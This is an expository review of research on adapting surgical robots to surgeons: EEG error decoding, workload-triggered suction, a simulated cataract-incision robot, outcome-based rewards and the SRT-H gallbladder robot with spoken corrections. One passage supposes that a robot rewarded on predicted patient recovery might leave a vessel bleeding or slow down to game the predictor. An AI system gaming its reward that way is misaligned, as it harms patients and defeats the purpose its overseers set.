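Lingelbach and colleagues acknowledge that the lights may have influenced the recordings. They argue that the volunteers were mainly evaluating the action, because the differences appeared late and not in the early stages of perception. But the lights went out when the rod pressed the organ, not when the clip began, so a simple visual response to them could also have come late. A better test would include clips in which the lights stay on after a good press or go out after a bad one. If the decoder was detecting responses to the lights rather than to the action, it would be of little use in surgery.

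Lingelbach and colleagues suggest letting people feel the pressure, which would reduce the need for lights. They also want to repeat the study with medical students or physicians. Surgeons might recognise a bad movement earlier than novices and without lights, which could make the brain signal clearer. But they might also disagree about what counts as bad, since choices in real operations are rarely as simple as pressing or missing a target.

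Fatigue and boredom could also weaken the signal. The clips and the gaps between them took about 40 minutes, plus breaks, and Lingelbach and colleagues leave the effect of tiredness to future research. In one experiment that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, people helped a robot explore a large virtual maze, and some grew bored in the second half and their error responses weakened. An observer who watches a competent robot for hours could become bored too.

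### Watching is different from operating

The volunteers in Stuttgart only watched, whereas a surgeon at a console is also moving instruments, making decisions and talking to colleagues, any of which can change the EEG.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego recorded EEG from 15 surgeons in training and five graduate students from outside medicine while they operated a da Vinci console in three simulated exercises. Software checked every video frame for errors such as a dropped object, an overly tight grip or a collision between instruments. The researchers compared EEG from the frames with and without errors.

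The recordings differed significantly in 79 of 95 combinations of electrode and frequency band, but the comparison covered about 368,000 frames, enough to make even tiny differences statistically significant. The largest difference was 0.175 standard deviations, which would give a single measure an AUC of about 55 under the same normal model as before. Combining measures might do better, but the group did not test whether a decoder could recognise individual errors. The simulator also displayed coloured and written warnings when something went wrong, so this study had much the same problem as the one with the lights.

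A decoder can detect error signals in the brain activity of people who are controlling a machine. In *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, people imagined reaching or resting, and a wearable robot moved or stayed still in response. A decoder detected mismatches between the person's command and the robot's action with an average AUC of 77, even in people whose recordings were not used to train it. The task was much simpler than surgery, though.

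Concentrating on something else can also weaken the signal. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which people steered a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and the arm sometimes stopped unexpectedly. Their error responses were smaller when mental workload was high. If this also happens to surgeons, the signal would be weakest during the hardest parts of an operation. Software could then mistake a missing signal for approval, just as it could with a missing correction.

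The brain of a surgeon at the controls can also respond to mistakes unrelated to the robot's policy, such as a slip of her own hand or an assistant passing the wrong instrument. A decoder that only detects errors cannot identify their source. This problem could not arise with the Stuttgart volunteers, because only the robot was acting.

Wearing the sensors seems to be less of an obstacle. *Multimodal physiological correlates of surgeon stress in live robot-assisted surgery* (Wei, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) reports EEG recordings from seven senior urologists, each made during one operation on a patient, without interrupting any of the procedures. Their measurements used only two scalp electrodes, compared with 64 in Stuttgart. But they compared the recordings with the surgeons' stress over three-minute periods, which are far too long to identify a bad movement.

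### Using the signal to stop the robot

*OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026) describes an Oklahoma State University project that aims to use error signals immediately. A person wearing an EEG cap operates a robot remotely. When the system detects an error signal, it can slow the robot, stop it or return control to the person. Hemanth Manjunatha, who leads the project, points out that the brain reacts to a mistake faster than a person can move a hand to correct it.

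His argument works only if both the brain and the decoder are fast. In Stuttgart, the signals from early in the clip were the least useful, so a system that acted on them would make more mistakes. Sudden, obvious errors, such as an arm heading straight for an obstacle, may be easier to detect quickly. The university reports no detection rates, delays or trials. Its main examples are nuclear sites and deep-sea inspection, and it mentions surgery only in a passing remark about complications.

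The project also includes two safeguards. The decoder starts with patterns common to many people and then adjusts to each new user, which should shorten calibration. The robot must also obey rules written in Signal Temporal Logic, a mathematical language for stating how measurements may change over time. A rule could require that an instrument stay below a certain speed whenever it is close to an artery. The rules apply whatever the decoder detects, but they would not make the decoder more accurate, and repeated false alarms could still interrupt an operation at awkward moments.

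### Adding eye and body signals

To address the delay, Lingelbach and colleagues propose combining EEG with eye tracking and other measurements from the body. A person's gaze may settle on a mistake, or their blinking may change, before the best EEG signals arrive. Eye movements could also mark when the person noticed the problem, so that the decoder can examine the right part of the recording. For stopping a robot, the researchers suggest a cautious setting that catches nearly every bad action.

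Such a setting would need far better signals than EEG alone has provided. Under the normal model, catching 95% of bad actions while flagging only 5% of good ones requires an AUC of about 99. If 50 of every 1,000 actions were bad, half of the alarms would still be false.

Combining EEG with other information can help, but the gains have been modest so far. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, using two existing collections of recordings from people who had watched robots make mistakes. In the first, EEG alone gave an AUC of 77, the other information alone gave 72, and the two together gave 83. In the second, the other information was no better than guessing, and adding it to the EEG raised the AUC only from 76 to 77.

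Although EEG helped on average, it did not improve the system's prediction in about three in ten samples from each collection. Yu and colleagues therefore trained software to estimate when EEG was likely to help and to ignore it otherwise. When they let EEG influence only 40% of the predictions, the system kept 69% of the average improvement in the first collection and 87% in the second.

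## A suction tool that responds to the surgeon's workload

EEG can also help estimate how hard a surgeon is working over a minute or two, and a robot could use that estimate to decide when to help. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, Barragan, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried this with a robot arm that sucks away blood.

In robotic surgery, an assistant beside the patient usually handles suction. Some newer tools let the surgeon control suction from the console, so she depends less on the assistant but has another job during a bleed. The group at Purdue University wanted a robotic arm to take over suction when the surgeon was under strain.

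The researchers used a first-generation da Vinci fitted with open-source hardware and software for research. It has three instrument arms, but the user can steer only two at a time. To clear blood manually, the user has to stop sewing, tap a pedal, steer the third arm to the blood and then switch back.

### From brain signals to suction

The user wore an EEG cap with 32 electrodes and a pair of eye-tracking glasses. The software calculated how much of the EEG signal's power lay in each of four frequency bands, averaged over all the electrodes. The glasses supplied five more numbers: the width of the pupil, how often the gaze came to rest, how long it rested, how far it travelled and how closely its resting points clustered. A small neural network used these nine numbers to classify the user's workload as low or high.

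To train the network, the researchers recorded ten students passing a needle through a practice model, in ten trials of three minutes each. In alternate trials the model filled with blood. The researchers labelled all the recordings with bleeding as high workload and the others as low. They trained and tuned the network on the first 80% of each person's data and tested it on the rest. With 125 seconds of data, the network was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 25 seconds, its accuracy was two or three percentage points lower.

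In a second experiment, suction started when the classifier rated the user's workload as high. Another neural network, trained on 180 images, found the blood in the camera picture, and the arm moved in a straight line to the centre of the largest pool. The software did not steer the arm around the user's instruments, but it marked the arm's target in the user's view so that the user could keep out of the way.

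All the learning took place before the arm assisted anyone. The workload estimate affected when the arm acted but did not change its policy, so after a hundred operations it would still go to the largest pool in the same way. This avoids the risk of an untested update, but the arm could still surprise the surgeon. It might clear a pool of blood on one occasion and ignore a similar pool ten minutes later because her workload estimate, which she cannot see, had changed. Engineers can test the suction movement on a phantom, but whether it starts at the right time also depends on the surgeon wearing the cap.

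### Faster work, but no less blood

Participants practised on one day and were tested on the next, with manual suction and with the automatic arm. The results cover ten people, although the methods section mentions eight students.

| Average result | Manual suction | Automatic suction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 486 s | 334 s |
| Switches to steering the suction tool | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Time the two main arms were idle | 48% and 55% | 21% and 37% |
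| Time the suction arm was active | 18% | 30% |
| Workload reported by the user (six ratings out of 10, added up) | 35.1 | 23.0 |
| Workload index from the sensors | 0.585 | 0.527 |
| Share of the picture covered by blood | 13% | 14% |

Users finished about 30% sooner and felt less burdened, probably because they no longer had to stop sewing to clear the blood. But the view was no cleaner, and the workload index from the sensors fell only slightly, a change that was not statistically significant. Barragan and colleagues suggest that the suction tool added some mental work by blocking the view. Alternatively, the sensors may have failed to detect a real improvement, which would be a worrying fault in a system that relies on them to decide when to help.

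The same group reported similar benefits in two further papers. Yang, Layadi and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction for Robotic-assisted Surgical Settings*, found that 15 participants performed better and perceived a lower workload with the tool. Yang, Barragan and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction Architecture for Augmenting Surgery Performance*, tested nine new surgical trainees and also found signs of lower workload in their gaze and brain activity. Both papers report that the workload detection was 77.9% accurate.

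### Did the workload trigger matter?

These comparisons show that automatic suction helped, but not that triggering it by workload helped. To test that, the group would have needed a third condition in which the arm cleared blood whenever its camera detected some. The omission matters more because automatic suction had already reduced both completion time and reported workload in an earlier experiment, before the group added the workload trigger. Noguera describes that experiment in a master's thesis from the same project, *Controlling Cognitive Demands with Semi-Autonomous Suction Framework for Robotic-assisted Surgery*.

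The choice of labels is another problem. The network learned to tell trials with bleeding from trials without, but the robot could already detect blood with its camera, so the sensors were an indirect and less reliable way to detect the bleeding. Some of the 80% accuracy may not reflect workload, because pupils respond to the brightness of a picture and people look at blood when it appears. The lights in the Stuttgart clips raised a similar doubt about what the decoder had detected.

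In a separate test without blood, eight people moved objects between pegs with the controls either normal or reversed. EEG alone distinguished the two conditions with 78% accuracy, which makes it more plausible that brain signals carry information about workload. But that accuracy required nearly three minutes of data.

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, directly compared two triggers for automatic help, but outside surgery. Thirty people used remote-controlled arms to move blocks and test tubes. Ten worked without help, ten received help according to the state of the task, and ten received help when software estimated from their face, pulse, breathing and arm movements that they were frustrated, stressed, tired or sad. The two kinds of help differed only in what started them.

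Participants later reviewed recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt. Those whose emotional state triggered the help chose "focused" or "happy" 79% of the time, compared with 71% with the task trigger and 57% without help. But they completed 40% of the hardest task on average, compared with 57% with the task trigger and 53% without help. With ten people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either trigger.

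### Help when the surgeon is busiest

The suction arm starts to move when the software classifies the surgeon's workload as high. She then has to keep her instruments away from a third arm that is moving by itself, which takes extra attention when she may have the least to spare. She may also be slow to notice that the arm is heading for the wrong pool or blocking her view of the vessel she is trying to close.

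Liang and colleagues saw something similar: participants concentrated so hard on the camera picture that they missed an on-screen message announcing that automatic help had begun. Some then had minor conflicts with the arms over control. This was harmless with blocks and test tubes, but it suggests that displaying the suction arm's target may not be enough to keep a busy surgeon out of its way.

On the other hand, the arm relieves the surgeon of a job. Steering a suction tool takes more attention than watching one, so she might supervise the arm and still have attention to spare. The suction experiments support this argument as far as workload is concerned, and so does a study of camera control. *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested software that predicts where the surgeon will work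 next and crops the camera picture to centre it there. In 24 gallbladder removals, compared in pairs, the software reduced workload according to questionnaires, EEG and pupil measurements, and surgeons gave the camera assistant fewer instructions. The software itself does not measure the surgeon's state.

Automatic help can also make work feel harder. On the first and easiest task in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, people with either kind of help rated their mental workload at about 6 out of 10, while those working alone rated it at 4.3. The researchers attribute this to the effort of getting used to robotic arms that sometimes move by themselves.

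The results support the claim that automatic suction saves work, but they do not show whether an overloaded surgeon can supervise the arm and notice its mistakes. Barragan and colleagues measured time, movement, tool changes and blood, but not collisions or how quickly users spotted errors. Users took over the suction tool less than once per exercise on average, which could mean either that the arm worked well or that they were not watching it closely. The researchers could have found out by sending the arm to the wrong place in a few trials and timing how quickly users intervened.

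### Unneeded help and missing help

As with the EEG error signals, false alarms could outnumber correct ones if overload is rare. Suppose a surgeon is overloaded for six minutes of an hour-long operation, and the classifier is right 80% of the time both when she is overloaded and when she is not. It would detect overload for about five of those six minutes, but it would also report overload for about 11 of the other 54, so the help it triggered would be unnecessary more than two-thirds of the time.

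Unneeded suction is often harmless. If there is no blood in the picture, the arm should have no target, and if there is some, removing it may be useful anyway. But the arm can block the view or get in the way of an instrument. Barragan and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot identify the cause of a high workload. So when a surgeon is struggling with a difficult stitch, the suction tool might cross her view to reach a small pool of blood she had decided to leave.

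If help fails to start, blood can build up and hide its source. The surgeon can still steer the suction tool herself, but first she has to realise that the arm isn't coming, which may take longer if she has learned to rely on it. A surgeon whose pulse, gaze and brain activity change little during a bleed may also get less help than a colleague who reacts strongly to the same amount of blood.

Delay can have the same effect as a missed detection. One minute into a sudden bleed, more than half of a 125-second recording still comes from before the bleed began. Using only the last 25 seconds makes the response faster but slightly less accurate, and 25 seconds is still a long time if an artery is bleeding.

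If suction calms the surgeon, a system that acts only during high workload will stop, and the blood will return. Liang and colleagues avoided this by letting the help continue until it had finished its task, even if the person's estimated distress fell. They also required the estimate to stay above a threshold for one second before help began, which filters out momentary errors but not longer ones. Any interruption in the estimates restarted that second, so a sensor with a poor connection could keep help from starting.

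### Using a pedal instead

A surgeon could also press a pedal to send the suction arm to the blood automatically. This would keep most of the benefit of automatic suction without requiring a cap, glasses or a wait for enough data. The surgeon would also know that the arm was about to move, because she had just pressed the pedal. The manual condition in the suction experiment does not show how well this would work, because its pedal only gave users control of the tool, which they still had to steer.

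An overwhelmed surgeon may not think of using a pedal. Workload sensing might do better then, but researchers would have to test it against the pedal in a bleed that the surgeon did not expect. They should also include in the comparison a suction arm that starts when the camera detects a certain amount of blood. The surgeon would not have to remember to ask for it, and she could see what had set it off.

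### Workload sensing in 2025 and 2026

Workload detection does not seem to have become much more accurate since the suction experiment. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery*, a review by Agarwal, Ang and Wong (2026), reports that AI models estimate surgeons' workload from bodily signals with 65% to 79% accuracy. The review found no single measure that was continuous, unobtrusive, sensitive and specific enough. More complex EEG headsets can distract surgeons, cause headaches and lose their connection.

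Some published figures look far better. Atheef and Powar (2026), in *Estimating cognitive workload in robot assisted surgery using time and frequency features*, report a model that explains 93% to 99% of the variation in workload. But they defined workload as the average EEG activity in a region of the brain, then predicted it from other features of the same EEG, including its mean. A model can do this almost perfectly without measuring how hard the surgeon is working. They also trained and tested the model on recordings from the same people.

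Predicting how well a surgeon will perform may be more useful than estimating workload. In *Predicting task performance in robot-assisted surgery using physiological stress and subjective workload* (2025), Wei, Kimura and colleagues recorded one expert during 72 simulator exercises. Their model distinguished better from worse performances with 79.5% accuracy. The most informative inputs were the surgeon's own workload ratings, but the surgeon gave these after each exercise, too late to trigger help. Heart rate and muscle activity came next, and EEG was less informative.

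The live operations in Chiba give another reason for caution about EEG. Wei and colleagues asked the seven urologists to watch videos of their operations and rate how stressed they had been. Higher stress went with faster heartbeats, tenser shoulder muscles and a change in the EEG at the top of the head. A frontal EEG measure often associated with mental workload was not reliably related to stress. Given two moments from the same operation, the model ranked the more stressful one higher about 71% of the time. However, none of the associations remained statistically significant when the researchers used only non-overlapping recordings.

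The researchers also did not test whether the signals predicted surgical errors or harm to patients. They suggest using the recordings mainly after an operation, to find its demanding moments during a review. They also suggest that the surgical team might use the signals during an operation to reduce distractions or choose a good time to speak to the surgeon.

A suction arm that responds only to high workload would also fail to help a surgeon who has too little to do. Agarwal and colleagues report that low workload is linked to errors too, through inattention. Low workload could become the more common problem as robots take over more of the routine work.

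## A simulated eye-surgery robot that adapts to one surgeon's technique

Camera and suction robots help a surgeon who does the cutting herself. If a robot makes the cut, the cut has to suit the patient as well as the surgeon. Even if the robot learned the surgeon's preferences exactly, from error-free feedback, it could still cut in a way that is worse for the patient.

*Towards a Surgeon-in-the-Loop Ophthalmic Robotic Apprentice using Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Gomaa, Mahdy and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to adapt a cutting robot to an individual surgeon. The robot, which existed only in simulation, performed the first step of cataract surgery, a small incision in the cornea, the clear front layer of the eye. Surgeons make this incision to reach the eye's clouded lens and replace it with an artificial one.

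### How the robot learned to cut

The simulated eye consisted of cubes 0.01 millimetres wide, which disappeared when the blade cut through them. The robot received pictures from three virtual cameras, along with the knife's position and distance from the eye. At each step it could move or turn the knife.

The simulated robot first trained by reinforcement learning on a simplified eye, where it received a reward for cutting anywhere in the cornea without damaging other tissue. The researchers then moved it to a detailed eye and added a penalty for incisions that broke the rules of proper technique. A robot that started on the detailed eye never learned the task.

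After five million practice attempts, the group used an expert's recorded demonstrations to adapt the robot over another 500,000. A second neural network learned to distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and the robot earned more reward when its attempts looked like the expert's. This method is called generative adversarial imitation learning. The total reward at each step was

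*r* = *λg* + (1 − *λ*)*e*,

where *g* is the reward for resembling the expert, *e* is the reward for the task itself, including the penalties, and *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1. At *λ* = 0 the robot ignores the demonstrations, and at *λ* = 1 it learns only from them.

All of this learning took place before the robot's final policy was fixed. Gomaa and colleagues leave learning from live demonstrations to future work.

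### What adaptation cost

The group measured how often the robot completed an incision with proper technique and no damage to the eye, and how often it followed the expert's approach, which meant only the location of the cut. The group divided the cornea into a left and a right part and recorded demonstrations in each, as if they came from surgeons with different preferences. A random cut was three times as likely to land in the right part as in the left.

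| Weight on imitation (*λ*) | Cuts on the left after left-side demonstrations | Cuts on the right after right-side demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 80% |
| 1 | 70% | 84% |

Weighting the two rewards equally had no effect on where the robot cut. With full weight on imitation, the robot usually cut on the demonstrated side, but its completion rate fell from 99.4% to 83.5%.

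Gomaa and colleagues call this an expected trade-off and argue that the gain in adaptation is larger than the loss in completed incisions. They compare the two as percentages, but a failed attempt can damage the eye, while a cut on the less preferred side may only be inconvenient.

Some of the loss probably comes from how the group mixed the rewards. At *λ* = 1 the robot no longer receives a penalty for cutting the wrong tissue. The group could have kept that penalty at full strength and let the demonstrations influence only the choice of site. A surgeon could also mark the site on a screen. Demonstrations would be more useful for teaching what is hard to specify, such as how she angles the blade, but the group did not measure whether the robot learned this.

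The robot does not seem to have learned anything more specific than the side. The group also divided each part of the cornea into three sectors. With full weight on imitation, the robot's scores for the three left sectors were 18%, 28% and 24%, which add up to the 70% for the whole left side. Each sector's share of the left-side total was almost the same before adaptation, when the scores were 7%, 11% and 10%.

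The Heidelberg camera robot at least worked with a real surgeon, though only one. Researchers have since tested cutting robots outside simulation too. *SurgVIL* (2026) used a da Vinci robot to test policies trained partly on surgical videos, including for a cutting step in gallbladder removal. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports using, in a living body, a policy learned from surgeons' hand-held instruments.

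### Style, skill and bad habits

Suppose that a robot could copy a surgeon's incision perfectly. Whether it should depends on why she cuts that way.

Some surgeons' preferences are a matter of style, such as whether to cut the cornea on the side nearest the temple or slightly higher. Piao and Joo (2020), in *Site of clear corneal incision in cataract surgery*, measured the astigmatism (uneven curvature that blurs vision) caused by incisions at four sites in 212 eyes. It averaged 0.27 dioptres (the unit of lens strength) at the temple side and 0.34 just above it, and the differences between the four sites were not statistically significant. A robot could probably copy either preference without harm. However, Piao and Joo chose each site to suit the shape of the patient's cornea, and a robot that always used its surgeon's favourite site would lose that benefit.

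Other preferences fit the surgeon's skills. After the robot makes the incision, the surgeon has to work through it with her own instruments. Mujawar, Padvi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comparative Study of Surgically Induced Astigmatism* that the temple side is ergonomically better for right-handed surgeons. It therefore makes sense for the robot to cut there for a right-handed surgeon, if the site also suits the patient's eye.

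A surgeon may also habitually make a short, straight stab. Kevin Miller, an eye surgeon interviewed in Stodola's *Incisions in cataract surgery* (2025), explains that a straight stab leaks more as the pressure in the eye rises, whereas a hinged incision cut in two planes closes more tightly. A leak can let bacteria into the eye, and *Endophthalmitis*, a 2008 article on infection after cataract surgery, adds that incisions that are short for their width are less stable. A robot that reproduced this stab perfectly would get full marks for adaptation and might also get full marks for completion, which does not include a test for leaks.

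The robot cannot use the demonstrations to tell these cases apart, because in each case it sees the same cut repeated many times. More accurate feedback would only make it copy the bad habit more closely.

One solution would be to let the robot depart from a standard technique only for reasons related to the patient. Similarly, the *European Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgeons (ESCRS) Guideline for Cataract Surgery* (Wanten, Till and colleagues, 2024) allows doctors to deviate from its recommendations when a patient's circumstances differ significantly from the average, and recommends that they record why. But the robot's designers would first need a standard, and *Evaluation of corneal incision in femtosecond laser-assisted phacoemulsification* reports still no consensus on the ideal incision. The designers could instead set limits, such as a minimum incision length, and leave the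 rest to the surgeon.

### Learning from how patients fare

A robot could instead learn from patients' outcomes. Schmidgall, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery*, propose a large model that would learn many surgical tasks by imitating recorded operations. They point out that the quality of these demonstrations limits the model's performance, and suggest training it further on patients' short-term and long-term outcomes to make it safer than the surgeons it copies. The outcome data could come from any robot performing similar operations.

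They also suggest software that rates each part of an operation as expert surgeons would. It could give feedback immediately after surgery, but experts disagree about what counts as good technique and may share bad habits. Patient outcomes could expose such a habit, for example by showing that a popular incision leaks.

Surgeons already learn from outcomes in a simple way. According to *Astigmatism Management in Modern Cataract Surgery*, a surgeon can measure corneas before and after surgery to work out how much astigmatism her incisions usually cause, then allow for it in future operations. This works only if she cuts consistently, and the review cautions that published averages for this effect vary.

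Incisions are a favourable case because the change in the cornea is measurable within weeks and has an obvious cause. Many outcomes take much longer and depend on hundreds of movements. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes also depend on the patient's general health, and they expect this noise to shrink as data accumulate. That is true of random differences between patients. But if surgeons use a technique mainly in difficult cases, it will still look worse than it is, even with more data.

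### Predicting recovery from video

Prostate surgery shows how far researchers have got with a difficult outcome. The nerves that control erections run alongside the prostate. A surgeon removing a cancerous prostate tries to peel them away intact, but she may not know for a year whether she succeeded.

*AI model predicts patient outcomes from surgical gestures* (Heard, Deo and colleagues, 2026) studied this step in 147 robot-assisted operations by 26 surgeons. Trained raters labelled 75,824 gestures, such as cutting, peeling or spreading tissue. A year later, 51 of the patients had recovered erectile function. Each operation had several hundred gestures but only one yes-or-no result, so nobody can tell from the result alone which movement injured a nerve.

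The group's model predicted recovery from the sequence of gestures with an AUC of 78. The AUC rose to 85 when the raters also recorded where each gesture took place and what it was for. Both figures are uncertain because the test set had only 29 patients.

In *End to end AI system for surgical gesture sequence recognition*, Li, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) automated the labelling, which had taken people about 90 minutes per video. Their software learned from 294 videos to recognise ten gestures, and a second model used its output to predict recovery in 138 patients. The second model was right 79% of the time (95% confidence interval 67% to 91%), compared with 75% when human raters labelled the gestures. If about 35% of these patients recovered, as in the study by Heard and colleagues, a program that always predicted "no recovery" would have been right about 65% of the time.

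Li and colleagues also tested 2,484 features of the gesture sequences for a link with recovery. About 124 would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance alone. Of the 50 features most strongly linked to recovery in the software's labels, 25 were also among the top 50 in the human labels. This overlap is good evidence that the software labels gestures much as people do, but not that those gestures affect recovery.

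The distinction would matter a great deal if a robot used the prediction as its reward. Patients tended to recover less well when surgeons frequently used heat to seal blood vessels. Li and colleagues suggest that the heat may damage nerves, but also that the worse outcome may reflect bleeding when surgeons seal a vessel straight after peeling. A robot trained to maximise predicted recovery might therefore leave a vessel bleeding. It might also learn to work slowly and move the camera unnecessarily, because longer operations and more camera movement went with better recovery.

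It could even be blamed for somebody else's actions. Heard and colleagues found that movements by the bedside assistant were among those most associated with poor recovery, though they say they are "far from asserting *causality*".

The patient's health is also hard to separate from the surgeon's technique. Younger patients and those with better function before surgery recovered more often, yet adding patient information such as age and prostate size to the full model left its AUC at 85. This may be because the gestures already carry information about the patient, since a surgeon can peel gently only where the tissue separates easily. *Surgical performance metrics for 1 year patient reported outcomes*, an earlier analysis by Heard, Ghaffar and colleagues (2025), provides some evidence that technique matters too. Peeling remained linked to recovery after the researchers adjusted for other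 factors.

Even so, copying the right gestures may not be enough. *Surgical gestures as a method to quantify surgical performance* found that surgeons who chose similar gestures had different results depending on their experience. For example, the force a surgeon uses to pull on a nerve may matter more than how often she uses a peeling gesture.

For now, the predictions are better suited to choosing recordings for surgeons to review than to training a robot. Neither group used its predictions to train one. Li and colleagues' software can process a 20-minute video in about 11 minutes, but they have not tested it during an operation.

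### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can get better evidence about a technique by assigning it at random. Mujawar and colleagues randomly assigned 130 cataract patients to receive an incision either on the temple side of the eye or where the cornea curved most steeply. A month later, 94% of the temple-side group had at most half a dioptre of astigmatism, compared with 62% of the other group. One surgeon performed all the operations, and the groups differed somewhat in type of astigmatism before surgery, so the result may not hold elsewhere. But a developer could use random assignment to compare a robot's old and new incisions.

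Studying rare complications would require far larger trials. *Intraoperative Optical Coherence Tomography Analysis of Clear Corneal Incision* cites infection rates of 0.189% after incisions in the cornea and 0.074% after incisions in the white of the eye. Researchers would need about 15,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A surgeon who did 500 operations a year with corneal incisions would see about one infection annually, which is far too few for a robot to learn from her patients alone.

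A quicker measure is whether the incision leaks at the end of the operation. *Groove Loss Time* describes how escaping fluid fills the groove along the wound, making it disappear under the microscope. This result would be available within minutes and relate directly to the cut. But a robot rewarded only for watertight incisions might make them too long, which restricts the surgeon's instruments and obscures her view.

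## A gallbladder robot corrected in spoken language

When a surgeon objects to a clip going onto the wrong vessel, the feedback is immediate and concerns that one clip, unlike feedback from the patient's recovery. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen et al., 2025) describes a robot that people trained partly by talking to it. SRT-H (Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy) is software, developed mainly at Johns Hopkins University, that moves the arms of a da Vinci robot with nobody at the controls.

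The robot performs the middle part of a gallbladder removal. Before the gallbladder can come out, the surgeon has to close the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. The surgeon puts three clips on each and then cuts between the clips. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) publishes the robot's training data and divides this work into 17 tasks. One task is to grasp the gallbladder, six are to place clips and two are to cut. The other eight are to move the instrument back to its starting position, usually so that a person can load a new clip or change the tool.

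### From an instruction to a movement

SRT-H consists of two policies. The high-level policy looks at the camera picture and produces a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube", a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a correction flag, which is either true or false. The low-level policy turns one of the two instructions into movement, and the flag determines which one it receives. If *t* is the task instruction, *c* the corrective instruction and *s* what the cameras show, the robot's next action is

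*a* = π_low(*s*, *c*) if the flag is true, and *a* = π_low(*s*, *t*) if it is false.

According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account of the paper from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the high-level policy makes a new choice every three seconds based on the five latest pictures from the main camera. The low-level policy also uses two small cameras mounted on the instruments and plans about two seconds of movement at a time.

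In one video on the *SRT-H* project page, the clip applier overshoots a tube. Until then, the flag is false and the low-level policy follows the task instruction. At the high-level policy's next decision, the images show the open applier past its target, so it sets the flag to true and picks a direction that will bring the instrument back. The low-level policy now receives only that direction, so it stops trying to place the clip and moves the instrument. The high-level policy checks again three seconds later, as it does throughout the task. Once the applier is lined up with the tube, the flag returns to false and the robot tries again.

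No one speaks during this sequence. The correction is in words because the group chose language to link the two policies, so a surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking. Her instruction, such as "move the left arm a bit to the left", can replace the one from the high-level policy.

According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy chose the right task 97% of the time and the right flag 95% of the time, but the right correction, out of 18 possible movements, only 70% of the time. If these rates held during an operation, the policy would choose about five wrong flags in every 100 decisions, or five minutes of work. Most of them would probably do little harm, since the robot can reverse a small movement in the wrong direction three seconds later, although it can't reverse a cut.

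### Staging mistakes

Ordinary demonstrations contain few failures, so the Johns Hopkins group recorded mistakes on purpose. A person placed the instruments as if the robot had missed its grasp or lined up badly, then demonstrated how to recover. The group set the correction flag to true for these recordings and false for the ordinary ones. Axel Krieger, who led the work, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that his team had to predict which small mistakes the robot would make, and that this was probably the most complex part.

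The recovery recordings begin with the instrument already in the wrong place. If they included the slip that came before the recovery, a policy trained to imitate them would learn to imitate the slip too.

The group recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations, averaging about four seconds each, on 34 pig gallbladders. To get more than 500 from each gallbladder, they used clips that did not lock and scissors that did not quite close, and repeated each task many times on the same tissue before doing it for real. The training data therefore included a great many approaches to a tube but only 34 examples of what the tubes can look like. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the tissues because their anatomy was abnormal, for example because the artery crossed the duct, so the robot had no examples of such anatomy to learn from.

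Hansen and colleagues say that the demonstrators for their published clipping and cutting data were two experienced research assistants without a clinical background. A surgical resident had trained them, so in this data the robot learned from a surgeon only indirectly. Krieger, however, has spoken of training on videos of expert surgeons, and the university's press statement says the robot watched "videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons".

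### Correcting the mistakes a robot really makes

Staged mistakes cover only what somebody thought of in advance. The robot will make others, and each can take it further from anything in its training data, where its next movement is likely to be worse still. A method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, deals with this by collecting expert answers in the situations that the robot itself reaches. The researchers train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it work. An expert then supplies the right action for the situations it got into, the researchers add these pairs to the old data, and they train again. After *n* rounds the training data are

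*D* ∪ *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ,

where *D* holds the original demonstrations and *D*ᵢ holds the expert's answers from round *i*. A policy that keeps drifting to the left of its target will produce many situations to the left of the target, so the expert's answers accumulate where the policy is weak.

Asking an expert about every situation is tedious. In a variant called HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert watches and steps in only when she thinks it necessary, usually by taking over the robot's movements. In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), people stepped in by speaking instead. Lucy Shi and Chelsea Finn worked on both this system and SRT-H, which share a basic design in which a high-level policy gives instructions in language and a low-level policy carries them out.

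Their two-armed robot did household jobs: packing three objects into a plastic bag, making trail mix and cleaning a plate. A person who saw something going wrong said "stop" and then gave a correction such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider", which the robot acted on straight away. The software stored each correction with the camera images. After a round of these sessions, the researchers retrained the high-level policy to produce similar sentences by itself, but left the low-level policy unchanged.

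Spoken corrections during a task raised success rates by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and how far the robot had got. After retraining, the robot working alone did 15 to 45 points better than before. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so 15 points is a difference of three trials, but the improvement appeared in all three tasks. In bag packing, it also grew with each round of feedback. The people who spoke to the robot had no background in computer science or robotics.

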